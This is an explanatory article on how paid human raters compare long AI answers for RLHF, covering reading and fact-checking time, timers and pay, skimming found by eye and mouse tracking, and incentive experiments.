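# Reading burden, skimming and missed errors when people rate long AI answers

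## What does rating two long answers involve?

Human raters, who are usually paid, judge the output of AI models so that developers can train or evaluate those models. They usually do preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Some of those answers now run to many pages. To find out whether such a long answer is true, a rater has to read it and then look things up, which can take far longer than the reading. A missed error affects more than that one comparison, because developers use raters' choices to shape how their models write.

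### The task on the screen

Developers mostly hire raters through outside firms. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers on "data work platforms" for "preference selection", among other jobs. The labs publish little beyond that. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the process and adds that nobody outside the labs knows how they now divide the work between human and AI raters.

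NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public view of the task. It includes 40,476 comparisons and the instructions raters followed. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part, including specialists with a science degree or software engineering experience, and three to five people judged each pair independently. Each rater read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then two candidate replies to the last message. The rater chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither reply valid, but could not choose a tie. The rater then gave a reason in 10 to 50 words.

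The same instructions also asked raters to score each reply from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, tick boxes such as "Contains incorrect information", and write 50 to 250 words justifying each reply's helpfulness score. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check facts with a search engine but did not allow them to use a chatbot. Checking was therefore optional, and it competed for time with the required writing.

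### From clicks to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. Lambert's book describes three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' questions, then collects preference comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) gives the standard rationale for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

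The step from comparisons to scores rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, while an answer that scores 2 has about a 73% chance against one that scores 1. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

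Lambert notes that some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary choice between the two answers before training the reward model. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, and both may be wrong. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* says the single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and the design of the screen. A rater could choose answer A because they caught a false date in B, or because they never reached a false date in A.

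### Reading, checking and weighing

Rating two long answers can involve reading, checking and weighing. Reading means taking in what the answers say. Checking means comparing their claims, which are single statements that can be true or false, with a source outside the text. Weighing means deciding how much the findings matter, so that a wrong answer to the user's question counts for more than a slip in an aside. A rater can read every word without checking any claims, or find an error and dismiss it as trivial.

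*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) separates checking claims from weighing their importance. The team split 170 AI answers to questions about rumours that had circulated on Japanese social media into 1,913 claims. Three professionals then labelled each claim twice, once for truth and once for its importance to the question. When the question was whether an ambulance is free in Japan, the claim "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee" is both false and central, while a remark that the hospital may charge for treatment is supplementary.

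Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and 65% were supplementary. Where the annotators could settle the matter, both kinds turned out false at almost the same rate, about 22%. It follows that more than two thirds of the false claims sat in the supplementary material, which a rater in a hurry has the least reason to look at. (The rate itself says little about current systems, since the answers came from older models and the questions from misinformation.)

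### The reading budget

Suppose a rater has two answers of 800 words each. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading both answers once takes 6.7 minutes. If each answer contains 20 checkable claims and each claim takes a minute to check, checking adds 40 minutes. The total is about 47 minutes, not counting time spent weighing the answers or writing.

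The reading speed, 238 words a minute, is the only measured figure in that sum. It is an average, and most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the pair would take them from 5.3 to 9.1 minutes. People reading English as a second language are slower, and reading to catch mistakes may be slower for everyone. Brysbaert describes old speed tests in which students had to mark a word that did not fit its paragraph. They read about 310 words a minute on easy texts and between 130 and 212 on college-level texts. The harder texts account for some of that drop, so the tests don't show how much looking for errors slows reading, but 238 words a minute seems optimistic for a rater who is checking carefully.

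Twenty claims per answer is an assumption, and probably a low one for factual prose. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) used software to extract verifiable claims from thousands of AI answers and found 16 to 20 claims in answers of 300 to 370 tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and 370 tokens is roughly 280 words. At that density, an 800-word answer would contain nearly 60 claims. However, their software splits sentences into small claims, and they chose many of their prompts because they were likely to elicit facts. An answer that is mostly advice would contain far fewer claims.

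The minute per check is also an assumption, and the measurements suggest it is too short. Niwa and colleagues recorded 294 hours of work for 5,856 judgments, or about three minutes each. Their annotators didn't have to search for evidence, because they were given up to ten relevant web pages for every claim, but they did have to copy it out, which a rater would not. At three minutes a claim, the checking would take two hours instead of 40 minutes. In an earlier trial, reported in *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a fully focused annotator needed more than four hours for one text of about 400 words. Most of that time went to finding evidence, but it also included splitting the text into claims and recording how each source bore on them.

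Raters don't have to check every claim separately. Two answers to the same prompt often make the same claim, which needs only one check, and raters already know some of the facts. They also only have to decide which answer is better, so a rater who finds a disastrous error early in one answer may reasonably stop there, provided the other isn't just as bad. Even so, a thorough check takes far more effort than reading.

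Eight hundred words is long for an ordinary chat reply. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026), eight models responded to 28 topics with no length limit, and their average lengths ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. The replies in Wang and colleagues' data averaged 1,695 characters, or around 280 words. Their raters also had to read the preceding conversation, which was about another 440 words, so a typical task involves about four minutes of reading.

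Professional questions draw longer answers. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 averaged about 990 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 2,320, compared with 536 for the experts' reference answers. The extra length was mostly headings, background and discussion of undisputed points. Research reports, which an AI agent writes after searching the web, are longer still. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured about 7,500 words for Google's Gemini, 6,300 for ChatGPT and 1,800 for Perplexity. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 newer set-ups on 144 questions and found average lengths from 630 words for the small model Gemma 4 31B to 8,987 for Perplexity Sonar Deep Research.

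The table covers several of these lengths under the same assumptions of 238 words a minute, one claim for every 40 words, and one minute per claim.

| Two answers of this kind | Words in each | Reading both once | Checking both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat replies (Wang and colleagues) | 280 | 2.4 min | 14 min |
| Uncapped answers, Kimi K3 (*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*) | 441 | 3.7 min | 22 min |
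| The worked example | 800 | 6.7 min | 40 min |
| Legal answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Legal Research Bench*) | 2,320 | 19 min | 1 h 56 min |
| Research reports, Claude Opus 5 (Huang and colleagues) | 5,273 | 44 min | 4 h 24 min |
| Research reports, Perplexity Sonar (Huang and colleagues) | 8,987 | 76 min | 7 h 29 min |

People do rate texts this long. To test their scoring method, Huang and colleagues had three annotators grade six reports on each of 12 questions for breadth, depth and overall quality. If those reports were of average length for the systems that wrote them, the six on each question totaled 21,600 words, which would take an hour and a half to read without checking any facts. Few employers, though, are likely to pay commercial raters for seven hours on one comparison.

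### Measuring errors and agreement

Researchers need a verdict they treat as correct, called the gold label, to say that a rater missed something. Gold labels come from careful experts or an automatic test, take work to produce, and can occasionally be wrong. Niwa and colleagues merged three judgments for each claim under fixed rules. If one annotator found evidence that a claim was false and the other two found nothing either way, the gold label was "refuted", because finding evidence counts for more than failing to find it. If two found support and one found a refutation, they used the majority verdict. Two further annotators relabelled 50 claims using the same passages as the first group, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them.

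The miss rate is the share of errors in a text that a rater does not notice. If an answer contains five false claims and the rater flags two, the miss rate is 60%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. If a rater accepts four out of ten wrong answers, the false positive rate is 40%. The two rates can differ widely. A rater who notices one error out of five and rejects the answer because of it has a miss rate of 80% but has not accepted a wrong answer.

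Inter-annotator agreement needs no gold label. It is how often raters give the same verdict on the same item: two raters who pick the same winner in eight pairs out of ten agree 80% of the time. Some of that is luck, and kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of their verdicts. If they are choosing between two answers and each picks the left-hand one half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If they instead mark ten answers as "fine" or "contains an error", and each flags exactly one, but not the same one, they still agree on eight out of ten. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is −0.11. The same 80% can be decent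 agreement or no better than chance, depending on how lopsided the verdicts are, which the length of the answers may affect.

Published kappas also depend on what data the researchers discarded before calculating them. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, using a variant that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three closest verdicts on each pair of answers and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. The 0.89 therefore doesn't measure how often raters agree when they first see two answers.

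### False claims and matters of taste

High agreement does not show that raters are right. If three raters all miss the same false date, they have 100% agreement and a 100% miss rate.

Missed errors are hardly a problem when raters judge matters of taste. Two raters who disagree about whether an answer is too chatty may both be reporting their preferences accurately, and a developer who wants to please most users can sensibly average their ratings. But whether an ambulance ride in Japan costs money is a factual question. A rater with ordinary preferences can get it wrong by hurrying, so adding more raters helps only if some of them check the fact.

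The line between claims that can be judged true or false and those that can't is not always sharp. Niwa and colleagues set aside 9% of their claims as impossible to judge, such as "The government should be more transparent". They also set aside the statement that Japan spends a large budget on scholarships for foreign students, though adding a figure would have made it checkable. Another 29% of the claims were factual, but the available pages did not settle them, so a rater may be unable to reach the right verdict even when one exists.

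Preference data usually records disagreement over a subjective task in the same way as disagreement caused by a missed error. Wang and colleagues explain that when raters disagree widely, either the task was too subjective or some of them missed something important, and they discard the pair in both cases. Their rule for outliers, which keeps the three ratings that agree most, can do more harm by recording the wrong winner. Suppose four raters find answer A slightly better, and a fifth looks up its main claim, finds it false and marks B as much better. The rule drops the fifth rating, and the comparison enters the training data as a win for A.

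## How much time and pay do raters get?

Since 2023, workers and leaked documents have described deadlines ranging from three minutes to several hours per task, and pay from about $14 to more than $150 an hour. Most of the workers with the shortest deadlines are also among the lowest paid. These accounts are good evidence that raters are under pressure, but they don't show how many errors raters missed because of it.

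### Timers and target times

The fullest figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Of these workers, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them thought this was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because they couldn't finish in time, and 33% did so every week.

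The survey probably overstates how common these problems are. The organisers tested it on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks, where people with a grievance had more reason to answer. Respondents also included content moderators, search raters and writers, so the percentages don't apply directly to people who compare chatbot answers.

In the interviews, one worker on Google projects described checking facts all day with five minutes for each task. A former worker at Outlier, a rating platform that Scale AI owns, had a five-minute target for reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, reading 1,190 words once would take the full five minutes.

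Google's raters had described similar deadlines two years earlier. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, drew on accounts from six contract workers and on internal documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Under the guidelines, raters could look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. In one worked example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and the guidelines classed the mistake as minor. A rater who followed them might have left such an error alone even with much more time.

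By 2025 some deadlines had become tighter. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, reposts a Guardian article for which the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One of them had 30 minutes per task when she started and 15 minutes six months later, to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. If each task contained two responses, reading them took about four minutes. At one claim for every 40 words and one minute per check, the 25 claims would take another 25 minutes. The old timer was just about long enough for a full check, while the new one left time for fewer than half the claims. (At the three minutes a check that Niwa and colleagues measured, neither timer comes close.)

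Another GlobalLogic worker, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than quantity. Within days her managers were asking why she had spent an hour on a task, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". In December 2024, Google also stopped letting contractors on its Gemini models skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

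Google disputes parts of these accounts. In 2023 it told Alba that its suppliers, as the employers, decide pay, hours and tasks. It denied that an automatic system flagged workers for exceeding time targets, and suggested that some of those worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. In 2025 it said that ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is right, a missed error makes Google overestimate its chatbot's quality but doesn't directly change the chatbot, though Google could still make decisions based on that overestimate. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

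Reading the answers is only part of a timed task. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that hundreds of contractors review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A reviewer reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation and sometimes comes with a summary of the user's earlier requests. The reviewer then writes down what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of responses. Under one of the guides, an excellent response has to be accurate, clear, natural and "appropriately warm".

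### Unpaid hours and lost work

The median wage in the survey was $15 per paid hour. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone who earns the median wage for the median 29 paid hours a week and waits three more hours unpaid averages $13.59 an hour over all 32 hours. A quarter received no pay for training, as did 56% of independent contractors. More than half took unpaid tests to qualify for work that sometimes never arrived.

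The gap can be larger for newcomers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, a worker in Britain who earned $15 an hour. Over three months he did 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his effective wage to $11.25 an hour.

John's figures are one person's estimate. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) measured unpaid time directly. Its browser plugin logged 100 workers as they completed 40,903 tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Their median wage was $3.76 an hour, counting only time spent on tasks. Looking for tasks, messaging clients and managing payments took up a third of their time, and including that time lowers the median to $2.83. These were general online tasks from before the chatbot boom, so the wage doesn't show what raters earn now, but logging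 time is more reliable than asking people to remember it.

Unpaid reading can affect the ratings. An AI fact-checker in Florida told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that instructions often went through three or four revisions in a row, wasting hundreds of hours of workers' time, some of it unpaid. The fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all unusable work. A rater who isn't paid to read the latest revision has an obvious reason to skim it, and may then apply the wrong standard to an answer they have read carefully.

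Slow workers can also lose the work altogether. A worker on Google projects recalled a manager's warning to get their times down or lose their job. Nearly a third of survey respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. The report doesn't separate suspensions for slowness from suspensions for mistakes, and the workers themselves often couldn't tell which reason applied. Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear how to stay in good standing.

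Raters also take a risk when they complain about the pace. Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for the contractor Appen, wrote to the US Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Google's chatbot dangerous. In June, Appen dismissed six workers, citing business conditions. The six filed a complaint alleging retaliation over the letter, and got their jobs back by the end of the month. Google said the dispute was between Appen and its workers.

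### Better-paid work

Other people in the same industry earn several times as much. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports pay of $150 an hour or more for lawyers, bankers, programmers and other professionals, though their jobs are also insecure. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* describes a project that has employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at $50 an hour or more.

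Much of this money pays for work other than rating. The freelancers on the $50 project invent tasks that resemble real work in their occupations. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese feature by 科技迷M (2026), follows Katya, a former journalist who took work through the training-data company Mercor after seeing an advertisement promising at least $45 an hour. She wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours.

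Even at that rate, Katya couldn't count on the work. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. It also required monitoring software on her computer. In her next job, which was closer to ordinary rating, she judged chatbot conversations on points such as tone and whether the chatbot had followed instructions. The invitation arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call, and she worked until she had to sleep. Someone in her position has good reason to do as many tasks as possible before they run out, whatever the hourly rate.

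Hourly rates can also fall during a task. A worker writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, earned $25 an hour for a set number of minutes and then around $14 an hour until the task timed out. The worker writes that on many projects, people had to continue at the lower rate, prepare without pay or submit poor work, and sometimes did all three.

### Letting an AI do the rating

Another way to save time is to hand the task to a chatbot. On 22 September 2026, Cox (2026) first reported that contractors had been fired for this, in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. All three contractors Cox spoke to on OpenAI projects said the rules forbade them to use AI in their work, and two knew of people who had lost their jobs for it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their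 work. Another saw colleagues using AI "all the time" and called it "pretty much the one thing" that gets people removed immediately.

Nobody has published a count of raters who use language models to do their work. The contractor who said "tons" of people had been caught was describing a group of thousands, and the number who escape detection is unknown. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it removes people as soon as it confirms a case.

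The people who check whether raters have used AI rely on judgment, because an internal document bans detection software as unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and very fast work, so raters can get into trouble for finishing too quickly as well as too slowly. Comments that look human and are written at a normal speed are less likely to attract attention, even if the rater hasn't checked any claims.

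Ratings made by a chatbot don't contain the human judgment a developer is paying for, and the chatbot may share the blind spots of the model under review, though its verdict is not necessarily worse than a hurried person's. Contractors also had motives other than hurry. The one who admitted using AI described wanting "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. More time per task would probably not improve those ratings.

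### What an extra minute of checking costs

A rater paid a flat fee per task earns nothing more for spending longer on checking. An hourly wage can work the same way if the employer caps the paid time per task. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a video review might be allotted five paid minutes, and that anyone who took ten would still be paid for five.

Suppose the wage is $14 an hour, which two Telus workers in the report earned, and the cap is five minutes. The rater then gets $1.17 for the task however long it takes, so

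hourly pay = 60 × $1.17 / minutes spent.

A rater who finishes in five minutes earns $14 an hour. If extra checking brings the total to six minutes, hourly pay falls to $11.67, and at ten minutes it falls to $7.

Checking can still be worthwhile for the rater if it prevents a penalty. In money terms, it pays when

chance of an audit × chance that checking corrects the verdict × penalty > pay given up.

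If auditors review one task in 20, and five extra minutes of checking corrects a wrong verdict in one task out of five, the rater avoids an average of one penalty per 100 tasks checked. Those five minutes could have earned $1.17 on another task, so the extra checking pays only if the penalty exceeds $117, which is more than eight hours' pay. If auditors review half of all tasks, the penalty must exceed only $11.70.

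The audit rates are invented, because contractors don't publish them. A suspension of a few days would easily cost a rater more than $117, so the threat of one could make careful checking worthwhile even when audits are rare. But this works only if raters believe that the auditor will look up the facts. If the auditor only compares raters' answers, a rater who catches an error that everyone else missed may appear to be wrong. A GlobalLogic worker described meetings in which raters who disagreed had to agree on an answer, and she said the more domineering rater usually won.

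The calculation also applies only when another task is waiting. When the queue is empty, a rater loses no pay by spending five minutes on checking, although it may still raise their average time. But some Outlier tasks expired after an hour and paid nothing if the worker hadn't submitted them, so looking up one more claim just before the deadline could lose a rater the whole hour's pay.

### Would higher pay help?

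The labour reports can't show that low pay causes missed errors, because badly paid raters often have short deadlines and poor training as well. To separate the effect of pay, researchers have to vary it while keeping the task the same.

In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts tested how pay affects work on Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, workers sorted sets of traffic photographs into chronological order for different amounts of money. Better-paid workers sorted more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so they apparently felt no more generously paid than the others. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work at lower cost than paying for each word found.

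*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), by Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, tested bonuses that workers received only if their work was good. The bonuses improved results when workers proofread a text for spelling mistakes, which was the task most like rating. The bonus had to be large enough for workers to care about, but the exact standard for earning it made little difference. Bonuses had no effect on tasks where trying harder didn't lead to better work. They also found signs that workers on a flat fee expected to lose it if their work was bad enough, so even ordinary pay gave them some reason to be careful.

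Together, the experiments suggest that a plain raise would mostly produce more ratings, while a bonus for finding errors could produce better ones. More effort seems to improve fact-checking, since a rater who spends longer with a search engine will usually find more errors. But fact-checking is harder than proofreading, because a false date looks exactly like a true one. The employer also has to know where the errors are before it can pay raters for finding them, so it could slip answers with known errors into the normal queue. According to one Telus worker, the company already grades its workers every week on quality-control tasks, so part of the system needed for this exists.

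Neither experiment used long AI answers or raters who depended on the job for a living. They also didn't test whether higher wages attract people who know more, which is presumably why developers pay lawyers and bankers so much. One of the GlobalLogic raters in the article that Casilli reposted had to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics, subjects he had "no knowledge" of. A bonus might have made him try harder, but he would also have needed time to learn about the subjects.

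## Do raters read long answers in full?

Raters often don't read long answers in full. In studies that tracked people's eyes or mouse pointers while they compared AI answers, many skipped the ends of answers, especially the end of the one they rejected. This evidence is limited because it comes mainly from three studies, two of which used answers averaging under 150 words, and none of which counted the errors people missed. Time logs and older experiments on skimming supply some of the missing evidence.

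### Tracking eyes and mouse pointers

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of ordinary preference comparisons. In it, 300 people recruited online compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people judging each pair. The screen blurred all the text except a small area around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed what each person read and for how long. The answers averaged about 136 words, and the longest had 338.

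People paused on 55% of the words in the answers. They may still have read some of the other 45%, because readers spend almost no time on words such as "a" and "the". They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, which is better evidence of skimming. They also skipped about 40% more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose, although the rejected answers were slightly shorter.

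De Langis and colleagues suspect that people spot the weaker answer early and stop reading it. That can be a sensible way to save time, and missing an error at the end of that answer does little harm, since the answer lost anyway. But people also skipped words near the end of the winning answers. If one of those endings contains a false claim, the claim will enter the training data as part of the better answer. In 54% of trials, people reread something before deciding, and most of them finished on the answer they chose.

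Pairs of raters who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57% of the words). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily make ratings worse. But raters can agree and still be wrong, especially when most people skip the same part of an answer.

Even attentive readers don't look directly at every word. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used an eye tracker in a laboratory to record 24 people with at least a master's degree as they judged pairs of answers. Conditions were close to ideal, since the answers averaged 58 words and fitted on one screen, and participants could decline questions they didn't feel qualified to judge. Their eyes still never rested on about half the words. People can take in a short word without looking straight at it, so this figure is more a baseline for careful reading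 than a measure of skimming.

Participants in that study spent slightly more time per word on answers that earlier raters had rejected, according to the dataset's labels. This seems to contradict the mouse-tracking result, but the labels don't reflect the participants' own choices. The rejected answers were also shorter, which alone could produce the difference if people spend less time per word on longer texts.

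*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) is the only study that compared reading across answers of different lengths. It used webcams and mouse movements to follow 59 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who asked chatbots about topics of their choice and rated the replies. With short answers, people reached the end quickly and then reread parts. With longer answers, they spent more of their time on the early part and advanced more slowly. The slower progress doesn't by itself prove that people skipped anything, because someone who read every word would also take longer to finish a long answer. The individual records are clearer, and show that some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer.

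Chang and colleagues probably understate how common skimming is, because their filter would have caught people who didn't read. They flagged 39 of the original 83 workers because the webcam recorded too little reading, and removed 24 workers after also checking their written summaries. Some of those workers may have just had poor webcams.

Models that used only the text of the answers correctly predicted which one a worker would prefer about 55% of the time, while a model that also used reading time, reading position and mouse movements reached 64%. The further workers read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. Data of this kind can't show whether liking an answer made them read further or the reverse.

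### Does time grow with length?

If a rater reads every word once, the time spent on a comparison should follow a simple rule:

time = fixed time for the rest of the task + total words / reading speed.

At 238 words a minute, reading two 800-word answers should take 4.4 minutes longer than reading two 280-word answers. If raters spend much less extra time than that, they are reading faster or skipping more.

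It is unclear from the available logs whether raters read long answers in full. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses raters' response times to estimate how strongly they prefer an answer. It groups comparisons by length because longer texts take longer to judge, but reports that length does not fully explain the differences in time. Skimming could explain some of the remaining differences, but so could variation in raters' speed and in how hard each choice was.

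Other logs show whether raters had enough time to read. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes a pair, and reading 900 words takes 3.8 minutes at the average speed, so a typical rater could have read both stories. The fastest rater's median was 108 seconds, and reading both stories in full in that time would require 500 words a minute, with no time left for the ratings. The researchers kept this person's data, partly because the rater was trained in rapid literary analysis and partly because removing it changed the results no more than removing a slower rater's. This check shows that the fast ratings weren't unusual, but not how much of each story the rater read.

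*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports that raters took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. That is enough time to read about 1,660 words once without looking anything up. When raters also had to mark the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose by only 36 seconds. The researchers think the increase was small because choosing already required careful reading. This is plausible, but a rater could also mark passages after reading only part of each answer.

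Raters who listen to answers have less opportunity to skip parts than raters who read them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people took 79 seconds per comparison when they read the answers and 136 seconds when they heard them. Both groups found the task about equally difficult and failed attention checks at similar rates. The readers may have skipped some of the text, but the time difference doesn't prove it, because most people read faster than others speak.

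The strongest sign that people don't always spend longer on longer texts comes from a simpler task. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to judge whether news articles were relevant to a search topic. Without a time limit, the median judgment took about 13 seconds, and workers spent no longer on long articles than on short ones. They must have read a smaller share of the long ones or read them faster. But Smucker and Clarke list document length among the things that affect how long people need to judge search results, so the pattern isn't universal even for this kind of task.

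### How people skim

*Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) tested what readers retain when they have too little time. Each of 32 students had two magazine articles, each about 3,200 words long and divided into 11 pages, and just over five minutes per article. To finish an article, they would have had to read 600 words a minute. For one article, students could move freely through the whole text. For the other, they could see only the first or second half and had to read it at their normal speed.

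Students then judged whether statements matched the article. They did better on important statements when they could skim the whole text than when they read only half of it. They did not do reliably better on minor details or on conclusions they had to infer.

Duggan and Payne propose that a reader stays with a passage until the rate of new information drops below some threshold, then jumps to the start of the next passage. Readers with less time set a higher threshold, so they leave each passage sooner. Eye tracking in a second experiment fitted this account. Skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, more on paragraphs near the top of the page, and more on early pages than on late ones.

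The evidence is less clear on how well skimmers choose what to read. In the second experiment, skimming was no better than reading only the first half, or only the second half, of every paragraph, so the benefit in the first experiment may have come from sampling the whole article rather than from finding its best sentences. In *Skim reading by satisficing*, however, Duggan and Payne reanalysed the eye movements and concluded that readers could direct their attention to the most important information, and that this helped them remember the text.

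Earlier experiments, which used texts of 1,000 words or fewer, mostly found that faster reading damaged memory for main ideas and details about equally. Duggan and Payne argue that short texts without clear sections give readers little chance to skip selectively. If so, Duggan and Payne's own results apply better to a research report of several thousand words than to an ordinary chat reply, where a hurried reader may remember less of both the main ideas and the details.

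A wrong date deep in a paragraph is easy to miss under either pattern. Suppose a paragraph on the Treaty of Versailles opens by saying that the treaty formally ended the war between Germany and the Allies, and its last sentence gives the signing date as 1921 instead of 1919. A skimmer gets the point from the opening and moves on. The date adds little to the main idea, and the rest of the paragraph makes sense even with the wrong date.

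Even a rater who reads the last sentence may miss an error such as the year 1921, because nothing about the date looks odd. Readers slow down when something does look odd. One participant in de Langis and colleagues' study lingered over a remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, but still chose the answer that contained it.

Skimming may also make readers more willing to accept statements as true. In two of Duggan and Payne's four experiments, students were more inclined to answer "True" after skimming than after reading half the text, whether or not the statement was correct. They were judging whether statements matched an article, not whether the article was right, so this is only weak evidence about how raters treat false claims.

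### Settling for a good enough verdict

Duggan and Payne call the readers' strategy satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick used the same idea in 1991 to explain careless survey answers. A conscientious respondent has to interpret a question, search their memory, combine what they find and turn it into an answer. Krosnick argued that people cut these steps short when the task is difficult, when they are less able to do it, or when they have little motivation. His theory is about surveys, but all three causes also apply to rating.

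Long answers are harder to rate because the rater has to keep more claims in mind while comparing the two answers. Unfamiliar subjects and complicated instructions also make rating harder. A rater can reduce the effort by forming a view from the opening paragraphs and then looking only for a reason to change it.

Ability depends on the subject as well as the person. A chemist can notice a wrong boiling point without slowing down, while someone else would have to look it up and may not realise it needs checking. Raters who work in a second language also have to skip more to meet the same deadline. But skilled raters don't always read more carefully. The quick literary reader in the story study may have skimmed because experience made a quick judgment seem safe.

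Raters have less motivation to check an answer when checking earns them nothing extra, as is often the case under the pay and deadlines that workers describe. *Crowd worker strategies in relevance judgment tasks* (Maddalena, Roitero and Demartini, 2020) found that experienced workers often used keyboard and other shortcuts that sped up their work and raised their hourly wage. Using a shortcut to submit a verdict doesn't make the verdict less accurate, but the chance to earn more per hour also gives raters a reason to read less.

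Satisficing, or stopping once a verdict seems good enough, is particularly risky for facts because raters can't tell that they have stopped too soon. They usually know when they haven't understood an answer and can reread it, but a rater who misses a false date feels the same as if the answer had no errors.

### When a time limit does no harm

The main evidence against worrying about haste comes from the same news-article study. Maddalena and colleagues concluded that time limits both saved money and improved judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per article. For US workers, agreement between their combined verdicts and those of trained assessors (kappa) was 0.50 without a limit and 0.61 when the article stayed on screen for 30 seconds.

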